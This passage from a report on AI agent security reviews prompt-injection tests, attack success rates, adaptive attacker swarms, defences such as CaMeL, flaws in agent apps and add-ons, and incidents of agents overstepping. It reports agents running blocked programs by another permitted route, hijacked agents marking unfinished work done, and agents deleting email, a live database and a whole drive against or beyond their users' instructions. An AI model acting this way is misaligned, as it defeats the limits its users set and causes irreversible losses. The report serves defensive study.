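The averages also hide large differences between products. The limit on file locations reduced attack success in Codex from 100% to zero. In Claude Code, nominally the same feature made no difference, and 39 of 40 attacks succeeded with or without it. One likely explanation is that Codex's limit applies to every command, through the operating system, while the setting tested in Claude Code left another route open. The words "restricts file access" on a list of features are therefore weak evidence of protection until someone has tested the feature.

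Zhu and colleagues also compared running with no approval check against having a separate model review actions. The reviewer was the same fairly small model for every harness, but it still cut attack success from 95.6% to 29.2%. With the reviewer, attack success ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 82% in Codex, which suggests that much depends on which actions the harness sends for review.

Some attacks succeeded because a limit covered one way of doing something but not another. In one run, Qwen Code blocked an unapproved program, and the agent then ran it through a different program on the permitted list. The agent didn't need the unapproved program, since it completed the same task without it in another run. It was following planted instructions that described the program as a required check. Li and colleagues found the same kind of failure when a blocked write succeeded through the shell.

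*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to close such gaps between an agent's routes. Sharing one set of rules isn't quite enough, because each route may fill in details differently. Approval for clicking a button might then allow more when the agent uses it to run a command.

The system starts with a list of every route by which an agent can cause a given effect. It translates each request into a standard description, such as "send this file to this person", and applies one policy to that description. An approval is valid for one route only, and the system checks everything again immediately before the effect occurs, in case something has changed. It counts the action as done only when the service that carried it out returns a matching receipt.

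A reference version of the system with 60 routes behaved as designed in all 3,464 recorded runs, and its checks caught all 24 gaps that Zhu and Wang deliberately introduced into its route coverage. These tests used a model system, not a product that people use, and the guarantee covers only the routes on the list. It also holds only if every service checks with the system before acting, and a bank or an airline has little reason to agree to that.

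Until products include something like this, the designer can test her own limits with harmless actions. She could withdraw the agent's permission to send email through its connector, leave her browser logged in to her mail, and ask the agent to send her a test message. If the message arrives, the limit covered only the connector.

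## Testing whether hidden instructions can take over the agent

The designer's test message shows whether a limit holds when she asks the agent to cross it. An attacker would hide the request in a hotel page or an email, and whether the agent follows it depends largely on the model. Developers and outside researchers measure this by staging attacks on agents. The results vary widely with the test. For one model, Anthropic published attack success rates from zero to 57%.

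Labels and training make the model more likely to follow the user's request than instructions in a stranger's email, but they can't guarantee it because the model receives both as one stream of text.

An agent also cannot ignore everything an email tells it to do. If it reads in an invoice that the bank details are on page two, it should look at page two. If it reads that the payee has changed banks, a careful person in its place would telephone first. Both sentences look like ordinary information but imply an action. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that their best attacker was good at exploiting this by making the target action look like a step that the user's task required.

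### How a test is built

A test needs a task for the agent, an instruction planted in something the agent will read, a definition of success and a number of attempts. In one scenario from Kurakin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The agent also has tools for recording health data, which the booking doesn't require. The booking confirmation contains the planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to record an exact set of blood pressure and heart rate numbers.

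The researchers deliberately chose harmless goals, such as a false heart rate, because models also learn to refuse harmful actions. If the goal were to steal passwords, a refusal wouldn't show whether the model had ignored the planted instruction or had accepted it and then refused to steal. Testing harmless goals is also useful because routine steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, can together amount to ransomware. Still, attacks probably succeed more often in tests with harmless goals than in tests with harmful ones, so the results don't show how often users would be seriously hurt.

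A test can also miss attacks because of how it defines success. Kurakin and colleagues score only the step immediately after the planted text, so an agent that saved the instruction in memory and acted on it three days later would pass. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of delayed attack memory poisoning.

A tester can report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, 9% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios.

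### Current rates by setting

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September, has the most detailed figures. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The filters in the table are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the filters also include auto mode's check on the agent's actions.

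| Setting | Test | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |
| Screen control | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Coding, first attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
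| Coding, stronger attacker | The same 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Connectors and similar tools | Known attacks, up to 15 attempts | 0.0% | – |

The browser result is the most relevant to the designer, and it is very good. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so nobody uses the unfiltered version. But Anthropic's testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what she might meet, zero successful attacks in the test could still mean that attacks would succeed in up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

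The poor coding results come from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes it any request to Fable 5.1 that a classifier flags as risky cybersecurity work. Many planted coding instructions look like hacking, so Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the first coding test. Every successful attack in both coding tests went through Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks succeeded.

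So a safeguard against misuse by users made the agent more vulnerable to hidden instructions from third parties. Anthropic says it is working on this interaction. The perfect score on direct answers is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier had already removed the requests that most resembled attacks, and those that remained may have been easier to resist.

The figures for connectors come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions to hijack agents. It kept 1,804 attacks that worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases across all settings, and in 4.1% when the agent controlled a screen. The best rival in Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%.

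This comparison probably favours Claude. Anthropic reports only Claude models that were not targets in the competitions, since contestants tailor their attacks to the models they target. The comparison also predates Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that recent Gemini models score under 1% on attacks from the same competitions.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool responses succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the version. These rates are a little higher than Anthropic's, but the two companies used different attacks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

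### GrantBox and real privileged tools

Most tests use simplified imitations of mail or banking software. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to real tools instead. Their system, GrantBox, links an agent to ten MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud computing, databases, email, files and similar services. It runs the servers in an isolated environment that the researchers can reset after each attack.

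A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests that need privileged tools. Each request uses 5.67 tools on average. The model also wrote 50 hijacking instructions, each giving a plausible reason for a harmful action such as stealing or destroying data, shutting down infrastructure or tampering with people's work. The researchers combined every ordinary request with five randomly chosen hijacking instructions, which made 500 attacks for each model in each of two modes. The agent either decides each step after seeing the last result or writes a complete plan before it starts.

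| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

The overall average was 84.8%. Tampering with work, such as marking an unfinished task as done, succeeded most often in most combinations of model and mode. Models more often asked for confirmation before destroying data or infrastructure, especially when they had a plan.

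These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they measure something different. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the other models are also well behind current ones. The researchers added no defences and don't define what counted as a successful attack. They also suggest that more capable models are easier to hijack because they follow complex instructions better, but four models are too few to show this, and Google's newer results suggest the opposite.

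GrantBox shows how badly an agent can do when a developer connects an undefended model to powerful tools. Someone who builds an agent from an open-source harness and a cheap model may be in roughly that position.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers it to about 10%.

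Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025, against which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios break easily and others hardly ever, so extra attempts soon succeed on the weak ones and achieve little on the rest. When scenarios differ, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the risk.

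An attacker who learns from each failure can become more likely to succeed on later tries. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. If the odds per try had stayed constant, the second figure would have been about 26%.

Even if the designer encounters few attacks, an attacker can send the same email to everyone. If 100,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect 100 victims, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Many of those agents will run the same model, so the outcomes will probably cluster, and the number of victims could range from none to thousands depending on the email's wording.

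Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a fair reason to treat 200 attempts against a known scenario as a severe test. But anyone can subscribe to a consumer agent and practise on their own account, so an attacker may need only one attempt against the designer.

These rates alone don't give the chance that her agent will be hijacked this year, because that also depends on how many hostile messages it reads, which the tests don't measure.

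### The trend, and attackers who adapt

Newer models usually do much better on repeated tests. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a screen, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those figures correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic probably used the same 14 for Fable 5.1 in September, when attackers succeeded in only two.

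On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. In late 2025, Anthropic's browser extension let through about 1% of attacks from an adaptive attacker, a rate that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* called a meaningful risk. Cheaper models seem to be improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which people use for quick, repetitive work.

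But the same model can also get worse scores as the tests improve. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks, although some of the setup had also changed. The difference was much larger in coding, where Gray Swan's first automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and its stronger one succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks makes it look stronger than it is, because its developer can study those attacks and train against them, while the attacks stay the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) addresses this problem. As Kurakin and colleagues summarise it, earlier studies had tested defences against attacks written in advance, whereas real attackers can look at a defence first and then work around it. The researchers had language models rewrite their attacks in response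 to each of twelve popular defences, which raised attack success rates from nearly zero to over 90% for most of them.

Kurakin and colleagues extended the idea a year later. Their attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposes a planted text, sees how the target responds and tries again, up to 20 times. The agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. The table shows how often the swarm succeeded against each target across 100 scenarios, first with Gemini 3.8 Flash running the swarm and then with the more capable Gemini 4 Argon.

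| Target | 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Argon attacking, 150 tries | Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The last three are Chinese models that anyone can download. They are attractive for running an agent cheaply, but they had almost no resistance to this attack.

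Gemini 4 Argon would have looked immune if the researchers had tested it only with the weaker attacker. Defences improve down each column, but each one weakens across its row as the attacker gets better or has more time. When each Gemini model attacks itself with 150 tries, the success rates from oldest to newest are 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. On that measure, defence improved sharply once and has gained much less since. Argon is a different class of model from the three Flash versions, so part of its advantage may come from general capability.

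The attacker did even better when it could reuse methods from earlier scenarios. Starting with no prepared strategies, Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios, and in 95% when it could also record each new method that worked. Real criminals share methods, so a test that starts afresh for each scenario may make the defence look stronger than it is.

The tests were pessimistic in other respects, because the goals were harmless and the researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller experiment, they left those protections on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, their weakest Gemini model, in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older public test. With a different model running the swarm and only 25 tries, their attack succeeded in six scenarios, compared with two for the best reproducible attack from earlier work. Outside protections may help a good deal,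 but the experiments differed in too many ways to say how much.

### Training, filters and separation

**Training** teaches the model itself to give outside text less authority. OpenAI built an attacking model called GPT-Red and used it for self-play, in which the attacker learns to break the defender while the defender learns to resist. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the person typing tries to override higher-priority instructions, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content. The 0.05% figure may somewhat understate the failure rate, since OpenAI measured it with the attacker it had developed for training. The 3.77% figure matters more to the designer, because her attacker would be a stranger writing to her agent.

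Training a model to resist hidden instructions has the advantage of leaving the agent's tools and permissions unchanged. It needn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, unless the model starts treating ordinary content as an attack. But the model must still distinguish hidden instructions from legitimate ones each time, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that causes an error.

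**Filters** inspect text going into the model or actions coming out. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft also marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it more easily, a technique called spotlighting. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers block agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. This prevents the theft described earlier, in which an agent opens an address with a passport number at the end.

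Anthropic's results show that a filter can block many attacks, often without stopping a persistent attacker. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The filter made attacks slower and more conspicuous, which is useful if someone is watching for them, but attackers still eventually succeeded in most scenarios. In screen control, the probes made no difference to the two successes.

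Filters get in the user's way when they block harmless work. Anthropic's tables of attack rates don't show how often the probes do this. Its check on actions, the other half of auto mode, rarely blocked harmless work in the company's own measurements. Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a single well-written excuse can get past both the probe and the action check, the second layer adds much less protection than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

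**Separation by design** keeps untrusted text out of the agent's decisions about what to do. The plan-first agents in GrantBox are a weak version of this. They chose a plan before reading anything hostile, but nothing forced them to follow it. Planning first cut attack success by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but attack success rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does enforce the plan. For the request to find an invoice and pay it, it works roughly like this:

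1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: search the mail for the invoice, extract the payee and the amount, and make the payment.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. When it needs information from an email, it asks a second model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from. It knows, for example, that the payee's account number came from an outside email.
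4. Before each action, it checks a rule written in advance. The rule might require the user's approval for any payment to an account number that came from an email.

A hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox can't add a step, because the program exists before the second model reads the email. That model can only return a value, however the instruction is worded. CaMeL resembles the database fix that David C described, since it restores a separation between commands and data that language models lack.

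The hidden text can still supply a false account number, which CaMeL will put into the payment. Only the approval rule then protects the money, and the designer has to notice that the account is wrong. Protection therefore depends on someone writing good rules and on the designer reading the few prompts they produce.

CaMeL moderately reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Losing one task in twelve seems worthwhile for a guarantee that doesn't weaken as attackers improve. But the average doesn't show which tasks are lost. CaMeL suits jobs whose steps are clear from the request. "Read my client's email and do whatever she asks" is much harder, because the agent can't know the steps until it has read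 the email, and this open-ended help is what developers are trying to sell.

Other designs make a similar trade-off. Microsoft's FIDES controls how information flows through an agent, and Conseca has a language model write a security policy for each task. A developer could also apply strict separation only to payments and outgoing messages, leaving the rest of the agent flexible. That would suit the designer's work, since most of her requests involve reading and sorting.

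### Whether the problem can be solved or only contained

David C doubts that anything will remove prompt injection. The Decoder reported that OpenAI, despite having a commercial incentive to be optimistic, also admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. By July 2026, The Decoder was asking whether Opus 5 had solved it in the browser.

A model with no boundary between instructions and data might still fail only once in a billion attempts, which would be good enough for booking hotels. The improvement in test results is therefore a serious reply to the pessimists. But the best scores come from attacks designed for other models, and stronger attackers have repeatedly turned low failure rates into high ones. Kurakin and colleagues found that better models also make better attackers, so the next improvement in defence may come with an improvement in attack.

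A low average rate of successful attacks is less reassuring for an agent than for a person, because a trick that works on one copy of a model may work on a million. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and nobody concludes that office workers should give up email, but a trick that fools one employee usually has to be tried again on the next.

Those who think the problem can be contained accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit the damage. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same injection might do little harm in a tightly sandboxed agent with few permissions, but could leak data or change systems in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. Limiting the damage seems right, and it doesn't require predicting how good attackers will become. It also fits with Kurakin and colleagues' conclusion that developers should combine several kinds of defence and not rely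 on training alone.

Containment is hardest for the agents that developers most want to offer. An agent that reads strangers' emails, knows its user's private affairs and can send messages has all three parts of the lethal trifecta by design. Some attacks will use only actions the agent needs to be able to take, such as replying to an email, and a sandbox can't distinguish a helpful reply from one that leaks a client's address.

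The designer can still make a successful attack much less harmful. Suppose 1% of hostile pages would take over her agent. If the agent runs in its own account, with a mailbox used only for bookings and her approval required for every payment, the attacker gets some travel dates and perhaps a misleading reservation. If it runs in her everyday account with every permission granted, the same 1% of pages would expose her client files, texts and bank account.

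## Checking the agent's software and add-ons for security flaws

Hidden instructions work by misleading the model. An attacker can also target the software around it: the desktop app, the server that runs the agent, or the add-ons people install. A flaw in that software can be worse because the attacker may not have to mislead the model.

### Why the agent's permissions raise the stakes

Malware running under the designer's account on her Mac can already read her unprotected files, including the key to her client's server. But macOS blocks it from reading her texts and mail because she never gave it permission. If the malware can make her agent fetch them, macOS treats the request as coming from an app she has approved.

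An attacker who hijacks an app gains access to whatever the app can reach that the attacker couldn't already. That is nothing for a calculator, but most of the designer's list for an agent with Full Disk Access, a logged-in browser and several connectors. The security researcher Patrick Wardle compares agents to a building manager who has the keys to every room.

### The Muse flaw

Wardle, who founded the Mac security group Objective-See, published the flaw he found in Muse on September 21, 2026, four days after the Mac app came out. The app had an undocumented setting that controlled the address it sent dictation to. According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), any program running as the logged-in user could change that address without extra permissions.

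The next time the user dictated a request, Muse sent the recording to the attacker instead of Meta. It also sent the user's login token, which an app presents in place of a password. The attacker could read the request, add instructions that Muse trusted, and use the token to read the account's chat history and control Muse directly.

The token worked for the whole account, so an attack could extend beyond the Mac. Wardle used it to make Muse on his own iPhone report the phone's exact location and scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. Tech Times UK reported that contacts, calendars and reminders on a linked phone could also be accessed. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them. The attacker did not need to break into the phone, which has much tighter protections than the Mac.

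The attack did not defeat the macOS protection that stops one app from reading another's saved passwords, and it did not break into Meta's cloud. The attacker also had to be able to run code on the Mac first, but criminals often manage this by tricking people into pasting a command into Terminal. If the victim had already given Terminal Full Disk Access, that command could read their texts without Muse, and the flaw would mainly add access to the Muse account and the linked phone. For other victims, the flaw would let the attacker do nearly everything they had allowed Muse to do.

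Columbus reported that Meta removed the setting from the public version of the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix on September 22. He had published working attack code without warning Meta first, so anyone could have copied the attack before the fix. He told The Hacker News that he wanted users to understand the risk, and that going public is often the fastest way to get such a bug fixed.

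David Singleton of Meta called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. This is accurate, but the flaw is still a concern because privilege escalation gives a program powers it shouldn't have, and an agent with broad permissions has many powers that another program could gain. Wardle also warned that security software might miss the attack, since the commands come from a normal app that Meta has signed.

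### The flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, also found by Wardle's group, along with a fix. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026) summarises how the flaw worked.

The app consists of several programs that send each other requests. Before accepting a request, the main program checks the digital signatures of the program that sent it, the program that started that one, and the one before that, to confirm that all three come from OpenAI. But one of the trusted programs was a script interpreter, which runs any script it receives. The checks confirmed that the interpreter was genuine, but they didn't identify who had written the script. Checking three levels added little protection, because copies of the same interpreter could fill all three.

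Wardle called the flaw "insanely trivial" to exploit. It let an attacker read chat logs and make ChatGPT run commands, for instance to access the browser or another sensitive app. Loupia (2026) reported in *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations* that the flaw also exposed browser sessions, which would let an attacker use sites where the victim was logged in. An attacker would gain the most from controlling the app on a Mac with the Messages plugin, which needs Full Disk Access.

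The attacker again needed malware on the Mac first, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against real users. OpenAI told WIRED that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In early October the company was reviewing another report from Wardle, about the link between ChatGPT and its always-on Dots assistant.

OpenAI's Atlas browser, since withdrawn, had a weakness of the same kind. *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched* explains that Atlas consisted of two apps, and that another program on the computer could replace one of them with a fake. macOS then treated the fake as part of Atlas and gave it the permissions the user had granted Atlas. The researcher who found the flaw considered it less serious in some respects than one a website could exploit, because the victim had to download and run something malicious.

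All three flaws let other programs on the computer use a trusted app's powers. On a modern Mac, privacy permissions exist largely to limit what programs, including malware, can read. Many developers assume that nothing is left to protect once malware is running, which was reasonable when any program could read everything in the account but fits poorly with these permissions.

### A flaw that needed only a web page

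In September, Meta could at least point out that nobody had broken its cloud protections. Two months later the security company NebuSec did.

In Meta's cloud, Muse runs in a container, a sealed-off part of the user's virtual machine. The credential store and Sentinel, which checks outgoing traffic, are outside the container. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse* that on November 20 NebuSec showed how a single malicious web page could get past all of these protections. NebuSec combined three weaknesses, starting with one in the browser that Muse uses for jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs.

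In the lab, the user's chats and Muse's memories went to an outside server without an approval prompt. The researchers could also alter both and eventually reached the credential store. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes the result as a takeover of the user's cloud machine. NebuSec says that no real users were affected and that Meta fixed everything before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this by November 22.

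Cornelißen agrees with Meta's basic idea of assuming that someone will attack the agent and limiting the damage. The layers did make the attack harder, since NebuSec needed three flaws instead of one. But each layer is also software and can have flaws of its own. If an attacker stole the credentials of the designer's agent this way, her rule that the agent must ask before sending email would no longer protect her, because the thief could send email without the agent. She would have to revoke the credentials with her mail provider.

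| Flaw | What the attacker needed first | What came within reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse for Mac | Code running under the user's account, then a dictated request | Dictation, chat history, and Muse on the Mac and linked devices | Within a day of publication |
| ChatGPT for Mac | Malware on the Mac | Chat logs, browser sessions, and commands run as ChatGPT | Acknowledged on September 25 |
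| Muse in the cloud | Muse processing a malicious web page | Chats, memories and stored credentials | Before publication, according to NebuSec |

Private material can also leak through a feature that has little to do with the agent's permissions. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that Meta suspended chat sharing in Muse in October after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some of which included internal company documents. An agent that reads a person's files will repeat parts of them in its chats, so those chats need as much protection as the files.

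### OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw continuously runs a program called a gateway on its owner's machine. The gateway receives messages, starts the agent and holds its credentials. Some owners make it reachable from the internet, perhaps to use it away from home. In early 2026, security companies that scanned the internet found tens of thousands of reachable installations.

A gateway reachable from the internet can still require a login token. But if the gateway has a flaw, an attacker can exploit that flaw from anywhere, and the gateway may hold the keys to the owner's mail and cloud accounts.

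Keeping the gateway off the internet helps a lot, but it wasn't always enough. At the end of January 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that could give an attacker the gateway's token if the owner clicked a malicious link. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser made the connection.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 130 OpenClaw flaws that entered the public CVE catalogue in 2026. The high number partly reflects how many people are looking for flaws, since anyone can read OpenClaw's code. A closed product with no entries may just have had less scrutiny. Catalogue entries usually name the version that fixes the flaw, so the age of an installation matters more to its owner than the total number of flaws.

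Add-ons are a separate problem, because an up-to-date agent can still run a malicious one. They include skills, which are written instructions and sometimes scripts, and plugins, which are packages of code that load directly into the gateway. Niu and colleagues cite reports of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official collection. In February 2026 OpenClaw began checking the collection with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. This should catch known malware, but a skill can also do harm through plain English instructions, which are much harder for a scanner to detect.

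Niu and colleagues treat these agents as small computer systems. The gateway is something like an operating system, skills are like installed apps, and plugins are like extensions that run with the system's own powers. For each part, they ask which protection an ordinary computer has developed and the agent lacks. Plugins lack two:

- Code signing, which shows who made a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since.
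- Privilege separation, which applies least privilege to each part of a program. A plugin gets everything the gateway has as soon as it loads.

The comparison slightly favors ordinary computers because, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't always have these protections switched on. OpenClaw also has some restrictions of its own, such as rules for particular file locations.

To measure the consequences, the researchers built 406 attacks and ran them on OpenClaw and two related systems, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models. They ran the real agent software in isolated containers and simulated only the Google services. Before each run, they planted fake credentials containing unique markers. Afterwards, software checked whether the markers had leaked into places such as an outgoing message, the agent's memory or the gateway's log.

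Attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the system and the model. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on every system without extra protection, regardless of the model. This is almost inevitable, because the plugin runs inside the gateway and the model has no chance to refuse. The test also assumes that the user has already installed the plugin. Even so, a better model won't solve this part of the problem.

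SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw built for security, cut the overall success rate of attacks against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. Part of the improvement came from removing features, including the one that loads plugins bundled with skills. That may be a good trade for many users, but it doesn't show that anyone has made such plugins safe. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 22% of the time on all three systems, so SeClaw made almost no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw against hidden instructions and against attacks on the agent's memory and settings.

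Newer models have replaced all five, so the exact rates are out of date. But protections that worked with one model may not help as much with another, so a reviewer should test the model and protections that people will use together.

### What a reviewer should look for

**Where login tokens are stored and sent.** Login tokens need secure storage. Fortune (2024) reported that ChatGPT's Mac app once stored conversations in plain text, which OpenAI fixed by encrypting them, and a token stored that way would be just as easy to steal. Secure storage helps but isn't enough, because the Muse attack relied on the app sending the token to the wrong place and didn't touch the stored copy. A reviewer should therefore also ask where the software sends each token, how long the token lasts, and whether it works on one device or all of them. In Meta's cloud design, Sentinel adds the real credential only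 when a request leaves for the network, so the agent never holds it. This design is sound, although NebuSec's attack shows that the credential store still needs protecting.

One thing to check is whether other programs can change the agent's settings, especially those that control where data goes, which programs the agent will run and when it must ask for approval. If these are in an ordinary preferences file, any program under the same account can probably edit them. A careful developer would leave testing options out of the public version, as Meta did after Wardle's report, and have the app reject any address that doesn't belong to the company.

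The designer can't inspect all this herself, but if she runs the agent in a separate Mac account, malware in her everyday account shouldn't be able to edit the agent's settings. Removing permissions the agent doesn't need also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

**Whether add-ons are signed and confined.** A signature identifies an add-on's maker but does not show that the add-on is safe. It is also only as reliable as the maker's control of its signing keys. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* states that an attack through outside software had affected the signing keys for its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps. OpenAI had to re-sign its apps and told Mac users to update by June 12, 2026.

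Confinement matters more, because it limits the harm even if the signature is misleading. An add-on that looks up train times needs to contact a timetable service, but it doesn't need access to the user's mail. If the agent can't enforce that limit, the reviewer should judge every add-on as if it had all the agent's permissions, and the safest choice is to install very few.

Muse shows each user a record of what it has done and plans to do. But Columbus found no console for a company's administrators and no way to export the record to the company's security systems. An employee could therefore give Muse access to a work mailbox without the employer seeing it in Muse's records.

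The employer may be able to see the connection in the connected service. When an employee links an account through OAuth, the common "allow this app" procedure, the service records the grant and an administrator can usually revoke it. If the employee pastes in an API key instead, there is no grant to find. Columbus advises companies to check the logs of who created API keys and the connected service's record of what each key did.

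## Testing whether the agent oversteps without an attacker

An agent that has no software flaws and ignores every hidden instruction can still delete the wrong folder. This is awkward to test because the tester has no attacker's goal to check against and must decide what the user would have allowed, which users rarely specify.

### Three causes, with a loss from each

An agent can overstep because it misunderstands the request, exceeds a limit it knew about to complete the task, or acts on a false belief about the computer it is using. "Knew" and "belief" are loose terms for a model, but a tester can check whether the limit was in the text the model received and whether what the model wrote about the computer was true.

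In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, without her approval. She wrote on X that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. The inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation, replacing older text with a summary to make room. By her account, the summary omitted her instruction to wait, so the agent began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac that hosted it.

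In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. In his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows can treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file being moved, so each file overwrote the one before. Gupta's request was clear and broke no rule. The agent only needed to check that the folder existed.

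These failures need different remedies. Stating the limits clearly helps when the agent misunderstands them. Yang and colleagues found that adding one sentence stopped their agents from attempting any unauthorised actions. Clearer instructions would not have helped Gupta, and Lemkin had already tried them. A limit that the agent may ignore has to be enforced outside the model, while an agent that may act on a false belief needs a check after each step or a copy of the files made before it starts.

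### What the agents could reach, and what came back

Two other losses had more than one cause. In late 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported on Reddit that it had wiped his whole D: drive when he wanted it to clear one project's temporary files. According to the agent's log, its delete command had targeted the drive instead of the project folder. He was using a mode that runs commands without asking for approval.

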